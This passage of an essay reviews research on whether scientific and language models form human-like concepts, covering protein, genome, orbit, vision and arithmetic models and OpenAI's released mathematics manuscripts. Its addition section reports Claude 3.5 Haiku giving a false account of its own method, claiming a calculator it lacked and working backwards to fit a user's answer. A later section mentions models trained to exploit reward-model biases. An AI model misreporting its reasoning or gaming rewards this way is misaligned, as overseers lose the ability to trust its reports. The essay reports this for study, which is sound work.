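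The standard for a match is fairly loose. A feature that finds every annotated region passes with a score of 0.52 even if only 35% of the amino acids it marks are correct. Some matches could therefore be near-match concepts, or fit a different human concept better. Simon and Zou describe three features that matched a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial receptors, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to that family, but the other two respond to such barrels in many proteins, a broader concept that biologists also have.

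At least 290 of the 433 concepts had no match. This small version of ESM-2 may lack them, or the autoencoder may have split or overlooked concepts that a linear probe would find.

Fewer than 20% of the features across all layers could be labelled with Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe what activated each of 1,200 sampled features. They gave it proteins with different levels of activation, along with the proteins' database entries. Claude then used its descriptions to predict the features' peak activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

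Many of the unlabelled features are therefore unlikely to be machine-only concepts. One of them responds to a helix built from repeated units of six amino acids, which structural biologists would recognise although Swiss-Prot has no label for it. However, Claude could consult the database entries when it made its predictions, and the test didn't check whether its descriptions identified the right part of the protein. The features that Claude described badly are better candidates for new concepts, but Simon and Zou leave analysing them to future work.

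Some of the features' apparent errors turned out to be mistakes in the database. One feature marks an amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding label, and another database, InterPro, lists the pattern in that one too. An automatic score counts the unlabeled protein as an error by the feature. In Go, the rules would have immediately settled whether the feature or the label was wrong.

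Simon and Zou also tested whether a few of ESM-2's features affect its predictions. Collagen has the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they increased the activation of features for this pattern at one glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability three positions later. When they did the same with features for glycine in general, the prediction changed only at the position they had edited. This is causal evidence of the kind that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela's chess network, but it covers only one simple pattern.

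Even where ESM-2 shares a biologist's categories, it may lack the explanation behind them. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store which positions changed together during evolution and learn little of the physics that makes proteins fold.

### A genome model's idea of a virus

Evo 2, a much larger model developed at the Arc Institute, learns to predict the next letter of DNA. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), it was trained on 9 trillion letters from all domains of life and represents many known biological features. These include the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they make a protein, and introns, the parts they cut out.

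It isn't known what share of Evo 2's features match known biology. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer, took stretches of DNA with a known annotation, and looked for features that were unusually active there. This method finds matches but doesn't measure what proportion of the features have one. The researchers put the features into an online browser covering 104 genomes so that other biologists could explore the rest. The features for exons and introns also worked on the woolly mammoth's genome, which was not in the training data. *Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the analysis, describes attempts to steer Evo 2's output with such features as at an early stage.

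Evo 2 is not clearly superhuman, and it does not outperform other programs on every task. Without special training, its two versions ranked fourth and fifth at identifying harmful single-letter changes in the protein-coding parts of human genes. They ranked first on changes elsewhere in the genome.

The best-studied feature is for prophages, which are phage genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA. It was active on known prophages in the gut bacterium *E. coli* and on CRISPR spacers, which are short pieces of foreign DNA, often from phages, that bacteria store as a record of past infections. The feature stayed active when the researchers scrambled the letters of the spacers. They concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and hadn't simply memorised phage sequences. But a scrambled spacer contains no phage DNA, so the feature seems to respond partly to places where such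 DNA usually sits, which makes it a near-match for the biologists' concept.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It identified the prophages accurately in some genomes but was active in many of the wrong places in others. Overall, it scored 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is guessing. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, so the single feature doesn't capture everything Evo 2 represents about prophages. The conventional program geNomad scored about 0.79.

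Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed 305 regions that at least two models in their benchmark had flagged as prophages but that were not marked as such in the reference data. Only 22 were likely to be phages, and another 92 possibly were. The other 191 showed weak signs of phage or looked like something else. The researchers think most of the flagged regions are real pieces of mobile DNA, which can move between genomes and look much like prophages.

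The models may therefore have a broader category than "prophage". But part of the mismatch may come from the human concept, because biologists can disagree about where a prophage ends. Phages pick up bacterial genes and carry them to new hosts, and old prophages decay until only fragments are left.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics offers a cleaner test because researchers can simulate a world whose laws they know. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun in 10 million solar systems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for unseen systems were almost perfect, with r² above 0.9999. This performance is not superhuman, since the equations that produced the data predict the orbits exactly.

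Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state. They made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state, and gave the model some further training on each. A model that had learned to represent the state should then give similar answers for similar states. This model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

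They then trained the model to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simpler model the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

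On this evidence, the model lacks a concept of force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the format of the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so the model had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this poorly. The best linear probe for position had an r² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A model that represents position this poorly can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

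They trained new models on coordinates without bins and added noise to the earlier positions in each sequence to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. The table gives the approximate r² of the best linear probes.

| Past positions available | Force | Size, shape and direction of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

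With 100 positions, the models represent the orbit as an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move that way. So they have a precise human concept, but not the one Vafa and colleagues tested for. Whether a concept counts as missing depends on which human theory researchers use as the standard.

The long-context result fits the natural abstraction hypothesis quite well. A planet's elliptical orbit keeps the same shape and orientation, while the force on the planet keeps changing. The ellipse is therefore more useful for predicting the planet's position far ahead, and the models with a context of 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions.

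The result with two positions is less impressive than its r² suggests. If **r** is the planet's position and Δt the time between observations, then for a short enough interval

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**Δt²,

where **a** is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees only the last two positions already has the first two terms, and needs the acceleration to complete the prediction. Limiting the model in this way nearly forces it to compute something like Newton's force. Liu and colleagues chose that limit because they already knew the law they wanted the model to find, which researchers won't know for an undiscovered law.

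Liu and colleagues' probes also don't show whether a model would use Newton's concepts in a new task, which was Vafa's original question. They speculate that models built around ellipses would fail on situations unlike their training data.

Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason for such failures in models trained on the board game Othello. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal next moves right. The original training had rewarded predicting the next move, which doesn't always require an exact board. The models tended to treat different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This grouping nearly matches the concept of a board position, and its cause resembles the likely cause of KataGo's trouble with rings.

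### Agreement among models of matter

Concepts that appear in several models trained in different ways are less likely to be accidents of one network. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take the positions of atoms in space as input, others take a molecule written as a line of text, and a few are general language models.

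The researchers mainly compared neighbours, meaning they ran the same structures through two models and checked whether structures with similar activations in one also had similar activations in the other. Comparing the activations directly would not work, because each model has its own activations in its own order. If both models place ethanol close to methanol and far from benzene, this counts towards agreement even if their activations look nothing alike.

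Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately agreed more closely with the best model, UMA Medium. Models that read text agreed to some extent with models that used atomic positions. Agreement between models with different kinds of input was nearly twice as strong for proteins as in the best cases for small molecules. Describing the activations took a similar number of independent directions across models, roughly five for a set of small molecules and ten for a more varied set of materials.

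These results support the part of the natural abstraction hypothesis that predicts machines will converge on similar concepts. They provide little evidence on whether those concepts are human ones, because the study didn't compare the models with chemists. Researchers could usefully extend it by asking chemists which structures they consider similar and treating their answers as a sixtieth model. Even then, a high score could hide concepts that only nearly match the chemists', because it averages over thousands of ordinary structures.

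Shared training data could also explain some of the agreement. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than models with the same design but different data. Many of the models were also trained on energies from quantum-mechanical calculations that rely on human approximations, so they might be converging on those approximations. Predicting these energies doesn't make the models superhuman, because the training targets came from programs that people wrote.

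Models can also agree closely when they are wrong, so agreement alone does not show that they are accurate. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the materials models large molecules unlike those in their training data, almost all of them performed poorly, yet they represented nearly the same information and all lacked details that matter for such molecules. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with other good models. The researchers think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since a model that agreed more with the others did much better on a broader test.

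### A signal for Alzheimer's disease

The clearest attempt to learn something new from a scientific model concerns a blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It used the model to detect the disease from DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. No doctor could diagnose Alzheimer's by reading millions of these fragments, but the model performs only about as well as leading protein-based tests.

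Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that linear probes could decode both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, the two companies trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, since earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

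They then built a simple classifier that people can understand. They started with seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 in all, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They fitted the classifier to data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. The scores below give the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing scores 0.5.

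| Information used | Score on 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about who has the disease in these two groups. But the intervals overlap too much to tell from 25 people whether it works better than methylation.

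On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire describes the result as the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a foundation model. But the concept isn't new. Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, and the lengths that stand out in Pleiades include 167 letters, a known length for DNA wrapped around a single protein core. Pleiades shares this concept with humans but gives it more weight than Alzheimer's researchers did. Grandmasters found something similar in AlphaZero's plans, which used familiar ideas in unexpected places.

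The model could also be using a shortcut in the data. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or merely correlate with something else, such as how the samples were collected. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, the DNA might break into shorter pieces. Success on a second group makes a shortcut less likely, but doesn't rule it out if both studies handled samples similarly. The classifier scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general.

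Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by examining the model's features, because a shortcut and a real sign of disease would both appear as features for fragment length. They could split each person's blood sample in half, store and process the halves differently, and see whether the classifier's output changed. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way.

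## 2022–2026: Whether divergence waits for general superhuman ability

The argument for postponement assumes that AI concepts stay close to ours until AI is well beyond human level. "Beyond human level" combines skill, which is how well a system does a task compared with the best people, and breadth, which is how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaZero is far better than the best people at chess, shogi and Go, but those games are all it can play. A language model that writes passable letters, poems and code has much more breadth, with moderate skill.

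If divergence depends on skill, programs that beat people at a task should show it and weaker programs at the same task should not. If it depends on breadth, chess and Go programs should not show it, however well they play. If it depends mainly on what training rewards, it might appear at any level of skill or breadth. Game programs alone can't show which of these is right. Image classifiers vary widely in skill at one narrow task, and language models have breadth without expert skill, so both add useful evidence.

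### Image classifiers

Researchers have built hundreds of image classifiers, from poor ones to a few that beat people. They usually score these classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) tested whether 84 image classifiers rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that should help a partner recognise the object. For each classifier, they mapped which pixels would change its decision most if altered slightly. They then correlated this map with the players' map and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that a classifier's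 maps match the human maps as closely as those from the two halves match each other.

DenseNet121, the classifier closest to people, scored only 38%, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among more accurate classifiers, the score fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate, named 85.8% of the photographs correctly but scored 22%, the same as a classifier with 63% accuracy. People mostly marked animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, while the classifiers relied more on the surroundings.

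These scores are rough, partly because players tend to mark the middle of a picture. A single average map, used for every photograph, did at least as well as half of the classifiers. The game also records which parts people believe are helpful, and they could be wrong. But Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off when 199 volunteers had about half a second to recognise animals in partly hidden pictures.

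In a second test, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, 2023) used the activations of 135 networks to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Networks that did better on ImageNet predicted this activity less accurately. Each of the two monkeys saw only 14 photographs, though the researchers found the same trend in three other sets of recordings.

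In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that networks became better at predicting these neurons until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then became worse. In a library of several hundred classifiers, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

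This resembles Olah's curve, but the turning point depends on what researchers measure. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) used small image patches for which people had chosen which of two distorted copies looked closer to the original. They counted a network as choosing the copy whose activations were closer to the original's. Untrained networks scored 64.3 for agreement with people, and the maximum was 73.9 because the human raters sometimes disagreed. ResNet-6, a very shallow network, scored 69.1, while EfficientNet-B5, a much more accurate classifier, scored 67.2.

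The best scores in that study came from classifiers with 20–40% accuracy on tiny versions of the ImageNet photographs, when others got about two-thirds right. So the decline began in classifiers that were poor by the standards of their field. Kumar and colleagues don't know the cause. They found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its agreement with people, which counts against the natural explanation that good classifiers learn to ignore distortions such as blur.

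High accuracy doesn't have to make a classifier less like people. Fel and colleagues added a second penalty to the usual training:

loss = classification error + λ × (difference between the network's map and the human map),

where λ sets how much the second part matters. Networks trained this way were both more accurate and closer to people than the same networks without the penalty. Linsley and colleagues found that they also predicted the monkeys' neurons better than any other network. Mehta (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, reports that networks trained to distinguish as few as eight broad categories matched human judgements of similarity better than leading large vision models.

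Other recent results are mixed. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) found that VGG16, an old classifier, was competitive with much larger and newer networks at matching how finely people distinguish colours. No network came close to human agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how 15 image networks and 30 larger models group shapes. Some of the most advanced commercial models were both accurate and human-like, but many were not. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) points out that such comparisons usually mix differences in training goal, design, data and size, so it is hard to tell which matters.

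Olah's curve also concerns how easily people can interpret a network, not how closely the network resembles people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant correlation between its measures of interpretability and how well models agreed with people about which parts of an image matter. But the comparison involved so few models that it could have missed a strong relationship.

Reliance on surroundings is a likely source of near-match concepts. A classifier that recognises cows partly by the grass around them will do well on ordinary photographs and badly on a cow standing on a beach. People labelled every training photograph, but the labels specified only the right answer, so the classifier could learn any method that produced it.

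### How language models add

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three language models that are poor at mathematics. Two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, add less accurately than a careful person would with a pencil. On all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

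Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number a partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a circle that repeats every T numbers, the position is (cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)). The main circles have T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together with the straight line for size, they form what the two call a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the models appear to add their rotations. The table shows how this would work for 36 + 59.

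| Numbers in a full turn | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Position after both turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | The answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | The answer ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | The answer is 95 or 195 |

The size of the numbers rules out 195. The last circle alone could then identify 95, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error could give 94 or 96. On the circle of ten they are 36 degrees apart, so the same error would do no harm. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use circles for accuracy, much as people calculate with digits instead of a slide rule.

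To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with values calculated from the helix for the right one. At the most effective layer, this moved GPT-J towards the right answer about 86% as much as copying in the real activations did. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two rotations, and the helix explained some other tasks, such as division, less well.

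Evenness, multiples of five and last digits are all familiar concepts, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal digits form a helix of this kind. The difference is in the procedure, since children are not taught to add by rotating four dials.

Researchers at Anthropic traced the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more capable language model. One part of the computation estimates the size of the answer, while another works out the last digit using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

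That feature was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This might count as a machine-only concept because people have no single word for what the journal's date and a sum in a school exercise have in common here, although it can be explained in a sentence.

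The model's account of its method was wrong. When researchers asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. On a harder problem, the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. When a user suggested an answer, it worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would fit.

A model can learn to explain addition from human explanations in text, but it learns to add by being trained to predict correct answers, so its explanation may not match its method. In that case, the model resembles the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, which reports what a person would believe instead of what the AI represents. Researchers therefore can't establish that a model shares a human concept by asking it to explain the concept.

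### What a recent model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of several Claude models, looked for the part of a model's activations that it could report in words. The method calculates, for each layer ℓ,

J_ℓ = E[∂**h**_final / ∂**h**_ℓ],

which is the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations, **h**_ℓ, on the activations of the last layer, now or later in the text. The researchers averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. A model turns its last layer into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. J_ℓ therefore gives each of these a direction in layer ℓ that makes the model more likely to say it at some point. The researchers call the activations that a few such directions can account for, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

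In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. Partway through, the strongest words in the J-space included "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither. In another test, they asked it to think of a sport and name it. The J-space contained "Soccer" just before it answered. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

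The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and typically accounted for only 6–7% of a vector that represents a particular concept. But that small part controlled what the model could report. When the researchers swapped one concept for another using only the part inside the J-space, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used only the part outside it.

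The other 90% or more need not consist of concepts people lack. When the researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, it supplied one without "adjective" appearing in the J-space. That label appeared only when they asked which part of speech came next. The model had used an ordinary human distinction without making it available for report, as people do when they speak grammatically. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a human concept that needs a phrase.

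For the same reason, the method can't measure how many machine-only concepts there are. A concept without a word would lie outside the J-space, mixed in with grammar and routine bookkeeping.

The result is more encouraging about deliberate reasoning. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. If a model needs expressible concepts to make a complicated plan, people have a better chance of reading the plan. They would have less chance of catching an error in an automatic judgement, and KataGo's judgements about rings may be automatic.

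### What reinforcement learning might change

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results such as correct answers or programs that pass their tests. As in self-play, the reward doesn't depend on whether the model reached the result in a way a person would recognise, so concepts that people lack could be useful. Unlike AlphaZero, the model already has human concepts when the reinforcement learning begins, and adapting them may be easier than forming new ones.

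*Verbalizable Representations* compared a model before and after this further training. Afterwards, words for the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading a user's message. When the researchers made the model begin an answer that went against its preferences, the word "BUT" appeared. In two models that researchers had trained to misbehave, the J-space contained words such as "reward", "bias", "secretly" and "trick". All of these are human concepts that became active in new circumstances.

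Another experiment had a similar result. Researchers trained a Claude model on invented documents about biases in the programs that score AI answers, then trained it further to exploit some of those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of 100 when the researchers kept the words and removed the conversation format. The further training had linked a concept from the documents to the model's role as an assistant.

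Training can also strengthen a human concept. *Verbalizable Representations* describes a model trained to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

These results suggest that later training mostly changes when a model uses its concepts and how much weight it gives them. They are weak evidence about the much heavier reinforcement learning that developers might use to teach mathematics or programming. The J-space can reveal only concepts that have words, and the comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from the rest of later training.

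A more direct test would use a sparse autoencoder to compare copies of one model from before, during and after a long reinforcement learning run, and find features that appear only later. Researchers could then test whether people can describe those features well enough to predict when they are active. If people could do this for most of the features the model had early on but few of the later ones, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning leads a language model away from human concepts.

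### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 manuscripts the model had written. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in computer science, and of a problem about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. If these proofs hold up, a language model has solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

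It is too early to say how intelligible mathematicians find the work. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the release includes solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but has not endorsed them. When OpenAI announced earlier results in September without publishing proofs, some mathematicians complained that the claims lacked detail and were hard to verify. Those complaints were about missing information, so they don't show whether the model's ideas are strange.

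The manuscripts may need work before people can read them easily. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, and that OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding major results by AI. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI also promises better citations and explanations in future releases. But poor exposition doesn't necessarily mean the concepts are alien, since many human mathematicians write badly about familiar ideas.

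A computer can also confirm a proof that nobody understands. About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). By 7 October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The discovery of this ordinary mistake within a day suggests that at least one proof was clear enough for a person or a program to check.

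Readers can learn little from even a clear proof about the concepts the model used to find it. Mathematicians expect a proof to start from accepted definitions and proceed by steps that others can follow, so the finished text is already a translation into human terms. Its readers, much like the spectators of move 37, see the result but little of how the model found it. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results, and those summaries are abridged.

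The manuscripts could still provide evidence of new concepts. If the model had found a useful idea that mathematicians lack, it might introduce a new definition that shortens proofs in several unrelated fields. Mathematicians could look for such definitions and test whether colleagues can use them on new problems. This would be a better test than the grandmasters' puzzles, because a written definition specifies exactly which cases the concept covers.

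### The evidence by skill and breadth

The table places the main results according to the skill and breadth of the system.

| | At or below the level of the best people | Above the level of the best people |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | Accurate image classifiers rely more on backgrounds than people do. A model that predicted orbits almost perfectly had no concept of force. | KataGo treats doomed rings as safe. AlphaZero combines familiar chess ideas in ways that surprise grandmasters. EVA-02 recognises objects better than people but is no closer to monkey vision than a 2019 network. |
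| Many kinds of task | Language models add by rotating numbers around circles. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a method of addition that it doesn't use. | No undisputed example. OpenAI's unreleased model may belong here for mathematics, but not yet for most intellectual work. |

Some form of divergence appears in all three cells that have clear examples, so it doesn't require general superhuman ability. Skill alone doesn't explain it, because weak systems also diverge and a change in training can make an accurate classifier more human-like. The results don't show whether divergence grows as systems become more general, because researchers measured it differently in different kinds of system.

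This counts against the first premise of the argument for postponement. A defender could adopt a weaker premise, that people can still find and understand the differences. Researchers worked out much of how GPT-J adds two-digit numbers. But even for this simple task, which the model gets wrong about a fifth of the time, they needed a detailed investigation and couldn't explain every step.

### Whether the game results carry over to general AI

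Evidence from games may exaggerate how much a general AI's concepts would diverge from human ones. AlphaZero's training rewarded learning a human concept only if the concept helped it win. A language model is trained to predict what people write about friendship, fear and unfair treatment, and it can do this better if it represents what they mean by those words. Much of its training therefore rewards learning human concepts, including many that depend on human limits and would be useless to a chess program.

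The results from addition and vision weaken this argument. Language models are trained on many explanations of how to carry a digit, and Claude 3.5 Haiku can recite the method, but it adds a different way. Image classifiers learn from human labels and still rely on the wrong parts of the picture. Human data can teach a system a human concept, but the system may use something else to make decisions. An AI could likewise describe honesty accurately and choose its actions by a different standard.

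The agreement between language models and people may also depend on the kind of data they share. Current models learn mostly from text, photographs and code made by people, which cover things people can see or have chosen to measure. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments, or from instruments that record things people can't perceive, may be less likely to use human categories.

In other ways, games may understate the problem. The rules of chess and Go define every piece and capture, so a program that plays them can't go through the change de Blanc described, where a better model no longer contains the objects its goal refers to. An AI scientist could, for example if it discovered that those objects were made of smaller particles. People have also studied both games for centuries, which leaves less room for simple ideas that nobody has noticed.

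Errors are also easier to find in games, because the rules determine who won. Ordinary life has far more unusual situations than a Go board.

On the other hand, a general AI has two advantages that KataGo lacked. Its training covers a concept such as harm in a huge variety of circumstances, and the attempts to defend KataGo suggest that variety matters. It can also learn a concept from a definition, as people learn about liberties in Go, although this only helps if it uses the definition when it acts as well as when it explains itself.

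How well the evidence carries over therefore depends on the kind of divergence. Near-match concepts are the most likely to recur in general AI, because any training does little to correct a mistake that rarely affects the result. Games are a poorer guide to how common machine-only concepts will be, since that depends on how much human data a system learns from and how much is left to discover in its field. Games are also a poor guide to how easily people could learn those concepts. Grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's ideas partly because the ideas concerned board positions they could see for themselves, whereas an AI scientist's new concepts might concern things that nobody else has observed.
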